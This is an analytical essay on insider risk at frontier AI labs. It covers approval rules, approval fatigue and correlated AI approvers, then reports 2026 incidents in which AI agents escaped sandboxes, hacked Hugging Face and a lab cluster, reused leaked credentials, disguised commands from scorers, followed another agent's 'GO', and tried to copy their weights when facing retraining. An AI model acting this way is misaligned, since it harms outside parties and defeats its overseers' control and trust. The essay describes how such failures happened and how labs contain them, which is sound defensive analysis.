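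A *k*-of-*n* rule has protected the internet's root key since 2010, and no compromise is publicly known. The key authenticates the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. Trusted volunteers from around the world meet a few times a year to use it, and at least three of the seven assigned to a site must normally be there to activate the hardware that holds the key. In February 2020, the organizers had to postpone a meeting while a locksmith drilled a safe that would not open. A similar delay would be much more harmful to a lab whose model was down.

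Cryptocurrency companies use similar rules but have still lost large sums to theft. In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million from the Ronin network, where a withdrawal needed five of nine keys. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine. Another organization had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period the previous year, and nobody had revoked that permission, so the thieves used it to obtain a fifth signature. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Several people had approved the transfer, but all of them relied on a web interface that the thieves had altered to show an ordinary transaction. The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea.

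Ronin and Bybit are real examples of the table's last column. An attacker could get all five signatures at Ronin through one company and a forgotten permission, and the signers at Bybit all saw the same false information. A lab should therefore consider what its approvers have in common as well as how many there are. If two people approve a new checkpoint after reading the same dashboard, whoever controls the dashboard may be able to deceive both.

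### Routine approval

The root key's ceremonies are rare enough for everyone to pay attention. When requests are frequent, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before running each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

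If a lab's staff were equally careless about weights, the yearly risk in the example would be 4.2 percent, barely lower than with no second approver. Staff are probably more careful, because the testers were not protecting anything of their own, and a request for weights comes from a named colleague with a written reason. Users of Claude Code also reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people do seem to read requests more closely when they are infrequent and substantial.

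Users also find ways to stop the approval requests. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let practically any command run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its own staff's reviews of the agent's commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless.

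A lab can reduce careless approvals by asking for approval less often. It can also measure how common they are by occasionally sending its approvers a fake bad request and recording how many approve it. This would replace the invented "one in five" with a measured rate, and approvers who know that some requests are tests are more likely to read every request.

A careful approver can still believe a convincing lie. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a fictional lab co-founder who has grown attached to an AI model and wants to save it from replacement. Two-party control stops him from moving the weights alone, so he invents a disaster-recovery project that requires the transfer. Real approvers also judge the stated reason, not the motive. Checking whether the project exists and whether the destination is approved would be more useful than asking whether the reason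 sounds plausible.

### Emergencies and administrators

Labs also need a procedure for when a service fails and only one qualified engineer is available. Most organizations let staff skip the normal approval in an emergency, and an insider could falsely claim one to get access. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, and planned to reduce them. A reasonable emergency procedure would give access immediately but alert several people, expire within hours and require a review the next day. RAND is much stricter at SL5, where a lab would accept a longer outage rather than weaken its security. The lab would also have no alternative way to recover a lost key, so losing one could mean permanently losing that copy of the weights.

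Administrators can sometimes avoid approval without claiming an emergency, because they run the systems that enforce it. Edward Snowden was a contractor and systems administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) when he copied a vast number of classified documents. After he gave them to journalists in 2013, the agency announced a two-person rule for its administrators. Such a rule might not have been enough by itself, because a colleague who would lend a password would probably also approve a request. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a civilian employee let Snowden use his credentials and typed his own password at Snowden's computer. Snowden denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

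An administrator who can reset a colleague's login could act as both requester and approver. Resetting an approver's credentials, restoring backups and restarting the approval system in a less strict mode should therefore also need a second person. RAND applies the same principle to physical access at SL4, where neither one person nor a pair can reach the machines that hold the weights without further approval. Two technicians on the same night shift therefore can't just approve each other's access.

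### Leaders who can override the rule

The nuclear two-person rule does not apply to the American president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Its purpose is to stop the officers who carry out a launch order from launching without one.

Two-party control at a lab can fail if the chief executive asks one engineer to copy the weights and another to approve the copy, because both engineers are then carrying out one person's decision. RAND suggests the chief information security officer as an approver for full copies. This is an obstacle for an engineer, but less of one for the executive who employs that officer.

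Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* why this could matter well beyond the company. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of these people's work, so a leader might need only AI systems that obey the leader personally, models with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to models much stronger than anyone else's.

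That report's remedies include rules that bar anyone, including the people in charge, from using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop a small group from secretly altering or deploying a model. The report also recommends telling outsiders what the strongest models can do and giving several independent bodies access to them, so that no single group has a monopoly.

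Under multi-party authorization, at least one approver must be able to refuse the chief executive without losing their job. This approver could be an independent board member or an outside auditor. RAND's SL4 partly meets this requirement. At that level, the lab empowers its security team not to compromise security for other stakeholders, and it vets investors and others with influence.

The main objection is that companies have good reasons to give executives broad authority. An outside approver may be slow or may not understand the request, and could block an urgent repair. Directors can also be loyal to the executive who recruited them. These problems are manageable if only a few rare actions need the outsider's approval, such as exporting a full copy, exempting a model from its normal audits, or changing the approval rules themselves. An executive could still threaten or replace the outsider,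 but that would be slower and more visible than giving an order to an employee.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless labs cut that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

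The example above gives some support to those who want fewer people to have access, even at a lab that has two-party control. If each person can act alone, cutting the number from 100 to 20 lowers the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 9.5 percent to 2 percent. If a theft needs a second approver who accepts one bad request in five, the same cut lowers the risk from 2.3 percent to 0.4 percent. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA announced plans to eliminate about 90 percent of its systems administrators, largely through automation. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still treated reducing the number of authorized people as a priority, warning that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

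But the formula doesn't account for the workload of the people who remain. If a lab handles 200 access requests a week, cutting the number of approvers from 50 to 12 raises each one's share from four requests to about 17, and they will probably read them less carefully. Each of the 12 is also a more valuable target for a spy and harder to replace. If the cut takes access away from researchers who need the weights, the lab will come under pressure to make exceptions.

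The two sides may partly have been counting different people. RAND points out that restricted interfaces greatly reduce the trade-off, and its suggested limits allow five times as many people to run code with limited output as to copy the weights. A limit in the low tens of people seems quite realistic for copying, but much less realistic if it covers every kind of research on the weights.

### AI systems as approvers

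An AI approver is available at any hour, can read the whole change or project plan, and does not get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, against 13.6 percent for the testers, and its rate stayed flat through long sessions. A classifier of this kind also stopped something very close to a bad access request inside the company. Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude had chosen a role with full administrative control.

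Adding a human to catch what the classifier missed would have helped little in the experiment, according to the published counts. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

That is a fairly strong argument for using AI to review routine requests, but a much weaker one for letting it replace the second person who approves access to the weights. The dangerous commands in the study were obvious, whereas an insider can word a request to suit the approver, possibly after practicing on a copy of the same model. Anthropic had the research company Apollo design attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes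 changes to production systems themselves.

An AI approver is also a new insider that can give others access to the weights. Whoever can retrain the approver or edit its instructions can decide what it accepts, so those changes need human approval. It is probably safest to let the AI refuse or question a request but not grant one alone. A bad model could then obstruct work but could not hand over the weights without a person's agreement.

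The problem is worse if an AI agent makes the request and another copy of the same model approves it. Both copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and misleading text that fools one will probably fool the other. If training has given the model a bad goal or a hidden loyalty, both copies have it.

Forecasting experiments give some idea of how much the errors of a model's copies overlap. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between their errors was 0.68, compared with 0.40 between different models, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

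If each of two approvers misses a share *p* of bad requests, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both miss

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

If each approver misses 11 percent of bad requests (*p* for Anthropic's classifier), two independent approvers would both miss 1.2 percent. With a correlation of 0.40 between their errors, they would both miss 5.1 percent. With a correlation of 0.68, they would both miss 7.9 percent, which is not much better than one approver. These are rough illustrations, because approving access is a different task from forecasting.

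Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. Another is that some questions are so hard that even unrelated forecasters would get them wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any estimate of excess agreement between models depends on assumptions about how independent models would behave, including how to account for question difficulty.

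In an approval system, how often both approvers miss the same malicious request matters more than why they miss it, because a thief benefits either way. Using a second company's model still helps more against secret loyalties than against honest mistakes, because the two models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty. A lab could estimate how often both approvers fail by sending the same fake requests to its human and AI approvers and counting how many both approve.

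## AI agents as insiders

AI approvers are a small share of the agents inside a frontier lab. By late 2026 agents write most of the leading labs' code and run a growing share of their experiments. They start training jobs, read the results, repair infrastructure and check code changes before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by April the company's use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

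AI agents need permissions to do their work, such as cluster access to restart a failed training run. Agents that run under an employee's account also inherit permissions they don't need. The employee may have forgotten many of these, but an agent stuck on a task can list and try them all within minutes.

Persistence makes an agent useful but can also make it hard to contain. OpenAI described a model that could pursue one objective through repeated attempts over a long time. During an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, which measures how few steps it takes to train a small language model, it devised a new schedule for adjusting the training. The model also often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit those limits.

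### Apollo Research's argument

In June 2026 the safety organization Apollo Research argued in a memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, poses the same insider risk as a person. The memo starts from the US government's definitions, which require that someone has authorized access to something valuable and does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". Since the definitions don't require malice, the argument doesn't depend on whether a model can have intentions.

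The memo argues that models meet both parts. They now work on classified military networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's AI platform. In tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and tried to copy their own weights. Some also secretly gained extra permissions or lied about what they had done. Apollo concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that from human insiders, although most insider-risk rules still cover only a "person" or "personnel".

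Apollo's memo is about government agencies and their contractors, but its argument applies at least as well to labs, where agents' access can include the systems that train the next model. The weakest part is the evidence of harmful behavior, nearly all of which came from tests designed to provoke it. Apollo concedes that models may not behave the same way in real use. A month after the memo, agents at OpenAI misused their access in an incident that nobody had staged.

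### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents could still reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages.

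OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. Agents that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes for each other in the package store. By late May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the notes, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

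Starting on July 10, the agents found login credentials that users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had accidentally made public. Using these and some previously unknown software flaws, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrative control over several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

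Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

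METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without hacking anything, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the codes. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes on the first day.

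OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for ready-made answers. METR's interpretation is more specific and draws on about 1,300 transcripts, though METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Neither account describes an attempt to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed.

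The agents also broke into OpenAI, gaining full administrator control of a research cluster on July 19. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Removing one intruder would not have been enough, because the next agent could use the keys it left behind.

### How far the comparison with people holds

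The July case supports Apollo's central claim. OpenAI had given the agents legitimate access to a package store, and they used it to reach systems they were not meant to access. (To Hugging Face, they were outside attackers.) But "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because agents differ from employees in ways that change how a lab has to defend itself.

The clearest difference between AI agents and human insiders is speed. On July 19 the first alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the security monitoring tool itself. At 15:59 they broke out of an isolated container and took over the machine it ran on. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the first alert. The agents had finished most of their work by then, though the same response would have been quick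 for an engineer like Linwei Ding, who copied files at Google over about a year.

Numbers matter as much. If each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of starting something harmful, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one case is 39 percent for 5,000 employees over a year and 86 percent for 20,000 agents in a single round of testing. The formula treats the agents as independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors, as AI approvers do, and an agent that finds a method can tell the rest. The agents at OpenAI posted a request for help, whereas a human thief takes a serious risk by asking a colleague.

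The agents did not all behave the same way. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6 percent used the message board, and perhaps most of the others never found it. Some agents that found it refused to take part, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI does not mention any agent that alerted a person, which is what a lab would most want an honest employee to do.

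When an agent inherits an engineer's credentials, the access log records the agent's actions under the engineer's name. An investigator may not be able to tell whether the engineer asked for a file, the agent went beyond its instructions, or someone stole the file and is blaming the agent.

Punishment doesn't deter AI agents the way it deters people. Ding risked prison and his career, but an agent's run ends within hours or days whatever it does. A lab can retrain or retire a model, but threatening to do so may make its behavior worse. In a 2025 test, the prospect of hostile retraining led a Claude model to try to copy its weights.

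Other differences favor the lab. A lab can put a model back in the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with an employee. After the attack, OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software its customers normally get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A lab can also read much of an agent's reasoning, which in this case was very frank.

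Agents do hide some of their actions, however. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. These deceptions were small and mostly aimed at the automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors use.

### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company ran the tests and had left the internet connected by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude therefore had no barrier to break through, although the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes both companies'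 models as having escaped. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a more troubling case from one of its exercises. Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

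Anthropic's preliminary explanation for all these cases is a combination of motivated reasoning and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The motivated reasoning may have led models that had been told their surroundings were simulated to explain away signs that the surroundings were real. The institute later replayed its scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model did not attack less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. That result points to recklessness, at least in this case.

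The institute also found that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in its tests. In one, according to OpenAI, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and thinks this may have contributed.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips for cheating on their tests. OpenAI called this an instance of misalignment similar to those it had already disclosed, and said the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

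On September 20 another OpenAI agent escaped, this time during training. Its task involved searching the web, but OpenAI had routed its traffic to an offline copy. The agent found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed, so the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for the second time in about a month (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

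The agent did far less damage in September than the agents had in July, and OpenAI noticed much sooner. But OpenAI had spent the weeks in between strengthening exactly these barriers.

There are probably many more incidents than the companies have described. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total is weak evidence of severity, since it could include every blocked attempt to open a forbidden page.

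Some agents also worked with little supervision, so their labs could have missed what they did. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes its monitoring of internal coding agents, but the company extended that monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents only after the July incidents. It had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from most evaluations. Earlier in the year, it had reduced the number of automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Some of those accounts may have belonged to ordinary software rather than agents, but letting an unmonitored agent use one would have been a serious security gap.

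### Four causes of harm

An agent can misuse its access because it has a goal of its own, because it pursues an assigned task too aggressively, because someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or because a human insider tells it to. The damage may look the same in the logs, but each cause calls for a different response.

Most of the known incidents happened because a model pursued its task overzealously. Training may encourage this by accident. If a task is broken or can be solved by cheating, the model earns a reward for getting around the rules and may learn to do so more generally. OpenAI found that its research model probed forbidden parts of its environment increasingly often during one training run. When Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks in April, it found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

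To test this idea directly, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that training on flawed tasks can be enough to produce such behavior. It doesn't show that flawed tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they were the only cause.

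"Overzealous" may sound too forgiving. The blogger thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's account of its persistent model, argued that a model is fundamentally misaligned if it breaks restrictions to finish a task when its user obviously wouldn't want it to, and called this "the most classic alignment failure of all". OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their incidents as misalignment. Distinguishing overzealous agents from agents with other goals is still useful in practice, because an overzealous agent may stop if it has an acceptable way to give up, whereas an agent with another goal would not.

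The most worrying cause is an agent having goals of its own, which is also the cause with the least evidence outside tests. The closest example in the July attack was a gradual drift in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help what they called the "swarm" or "collective". Others risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. Nobody had assigned these goals, but they grew out of the assigned tasks and seem to have lasted no longer than the test.

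Planted instructions work because an agent can mistake text it reads for an order. An attacker could hide such text in a web page, a bug report or a code comment. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. No outsider was involved, but the agent might just as easily have obeyed anyone able to write to that board.

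There seems to be no public case of an employee directing an agent to steal from a lab, but it would be an obvious thing to try because agents can search a lab's code quickly. Unlike an ordinary program, the agent might refuse, but a helpful-only version would not. When an employee directs the theft, the agent's own goals hardly matter, and the lab needs the same vetting and approval rules that it uses for people.

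These causes can combine. A hostile employee could plant instructions for a colleague's agent to find and follow, so that the access log would show the colleague's name.

### Sandbox tests

Labs try to measure this behavior before they release a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the company deliberately weakens a sandbox and records how often the model uses credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

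| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 percent is large and almost certainly real, but the gap between the two newer models means little. If each model were tested on 1,000 scenarios, chance alone would typically move each figure by about half a percentage point.

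The test measures what a model does when someone has left an opening. It doesn't show whether the model could break a well-built sandbox, as the July agents could, or how often real work offers such an opening. A rate of 3.1 percent is not small for agents that run so often. At that rate, if 10,000 agent sessions in a year contained a similar opening, the agent would exploit it in about 310 of them.

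The newer models may also behave well partly because they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 3.1 percent is therefore best read as a lower estimate of what the model would do when it believed nobody was checking, though it may be accurate.

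### Whether agents have reached weights

No company has reported that an agent copied or altered model weights in any of these incidents. That is easy to believe for every incident except the one involving OpenAI's research cluster, because in the others the agents were not working close to the weights.

| Incident | What the agents reached | Access to the lab's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 10–13 | Another company's servers, code and data | None reported |
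| OpenAI's research cluster, July 19 | Administrator control and 956 stored secrets | OpenAI has not said either way |
| Three Claude incidents, reported July 30 | Real systems outside the test | None reported, and the tests ran outside Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | A real software project | None reported, and the test ran outside Anthropic |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | The public internet and a chatbot | None reported |

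Control of a sandbox doesn't by itself give an agent its own weights. The agent's commands run in the sandbox, but the model that chooses them usually runs on other machines, connected over a network. The cluster that agents took over on July 19 supported the sandboxes, so it may have held no weights at all. But administrators' passwords and keys often open other systems, and OpenAI didn't say in either of its two accounts which other systems, if any, these ones opened. METR could not determine this because the break-in at OpenAI was outside the scope of its investigation.

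OpenAI's response is consistent with either possibility. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of the research models involved. It later moved their checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. A careful company would take these steps after any break-in of that size, whether or not it thought someone had touched the files. The deletions do show that copies were kept in ordinary research storage, where an agent working on experiments would be most likely to find them.

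### Tests of self-copying

An agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine could keep running where the lab couldn't stop it. The agent would have to be both willing to try and able to succeed, and researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

The best-known evidence that AI agents may be willing to take model weights comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Platformer reports that the model tried to steal and back up its own weights when testers led it to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. The scenario was fictional and extreme, and Anthropic found the behavior rare and hard to produce. The model was more willing to continue a copying attempt it believed it had already begun than to start one.

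In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. It splits self-copying into getting money and computing power, taking the weights, installing them on new machines, and staying in operation there. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could take weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

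That conclusion is now old. Apollo's memo cites a 2026 paper by Alena Air and colleagues with a much stronger result in its title, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. The July attack also required many of the same skills. The agents found credentials, took over servers, set up storage outside OpenAI and moved private files through it.

Those files were small, however. The largest single download that OpenAI describes was 731 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is nearly 1,400 times that size. An agent would have to move the whole model past any egress limits, then find enough AI chips to run it and keep paying for them. Open models are a much easier case because an agent can simply download their public weights. A successful test with a small open model is therefore better evidence that an agent can take over new machines than that it could steal a closed model from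 a lab.

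## Limits on AI agents' permissions

A lab can limit what an AI agent does without knowing whether the agent has a bad goal, is overzealous or is following planted instructions. An agent that can't open a checkpoint can't copy it, whatever its reason. Instructions alone are much weaker than permission limits. In the NanoGPT test described earlier, OpenAI told its research model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model found a flaw in it within an hour. Labs combine several barriers because a single one can fail.

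### Identity and credentials

An agent needs its own account to avoid inheriting all its user's permissions. OpenAI saw a case of this problem when it replayed some internal tasks with new safeguards in place. An agent noticed that something it had been using was gone, and connected to other machines in its owner's area without a good reason. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI judged this low in severity, but the agent was stopped only by the limits on the employee's permissions, which are much broader than those the task needed.

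With a separate identity, the lab can record which model acted, on what task and for whom, and it can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. A sensible rule is

agent's permissions = (what the task needs) ∩ (what the user already has)

where ∩ means that a permission has to be on both lists. The second list matters when many people share one powerful agent. Without it, anyone who can send the agent a message can use its access. As Stix and colleagues noted in 2025, AI systems as well as people can have privileged access to an internal model, so a lab's access tiers should cover both.

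A separate identity is useful only if other systems check it. Anthropic reported in its August account of its security work that internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating. A request therefore isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network.

Credentials should expire with the task. The number that work at any moment is

live credentials = tasks started per day × lifetime in days

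If a lab starts 10,000 agent tasks a day and gives each its own credential, shortening the credentials' lifetime from 30 days to two hours reduces the number a thief could use at any one time from 300,000 to about 830. The keys that OpenAI's agents left for later agents in July would have been useless if each had expired when the task it belonged to ended.

Never giving the agent the key is better still. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. A small program running outside that environment can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent can use the service but has no key to pass on. Scanning an agent's work for keys is a weaker defense. OpenAI describes a model that disguised a credential and openly said it did so to get past a scanner.

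### Workspaces without the internet

OpenAI now puts three barriers around frontier models in training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A sandbox restricts what the model's commands can do. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the work from the physical machine. Barriers in the network and cloud settings cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

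If each of the three barriers had a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw the agent could find, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. A shared service can make the barriers fail together more often than that. In July, OpenAI's package store was open to the sandboxes and had a route to the internet, so one flaw in it was enough to give an agent internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes removing potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigning the network so that no single break-in gives access to the internet or another internal network. Anthropic also retired shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

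In October OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Agents still need software packages, documentation and web pages to practice on, so the lab has to supply copies. Copies alone aren't sufficient, since the agent that escaped in September was already searching an offline copy of the web when it found the gap in the domain-name filtering. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers.

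OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. It is much better for a lab to learn this from its own test than from another company. But the flaws a test finds are weak evidence of how many remain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

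The offline rule also covers only part of a model's life cycle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research from internal deployment and public release. Once employees use a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

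A training experiment can therefore involve two models under very different limits. The model in training may be isolated while the agent running the experiment, perhaps an older model that staff already use, can read Slack and edit code. The agent's permissions then deserve at least as much attention as the limits on the model in training.

Outside evaluators need similar limits, since the Claude incidents of July and August happened in other organizations' tests. Anthropic now asks anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

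- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model itself. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model looks for a way out of the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Each task has to be solvable, because agents often look for another route when it isn't.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents the claim was false.

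If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

### Halting an agent

When the automatic shutdown failed in September, the agent kept running for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system to prevent a repeat. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. It does this on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. Those machines briefly store a job's permission to run, which accounts for the 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

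A job under this system needs continual permission to keep running. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output. An outage can therefore interrupt a lot of research, but an agent that disabled the system would also stop its own output.

At 10 megabytes per second, an agent could send out 90 gigabytes in two and a half hours and 350 megabytes in 35 seconds. The shorter time is a big improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to halt the job. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could send out 36 gigabytes in that hour. By November, according to EconoTimes, the system automatically paused a job if it detected that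 the model had reached the internet. This removes the wait in the case that matters most for theft.

Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop processes the model has already started, such as file transfers. A full halt should also freeze the agent's workspace and revoke its credentials.

### A fine-tuning experiment

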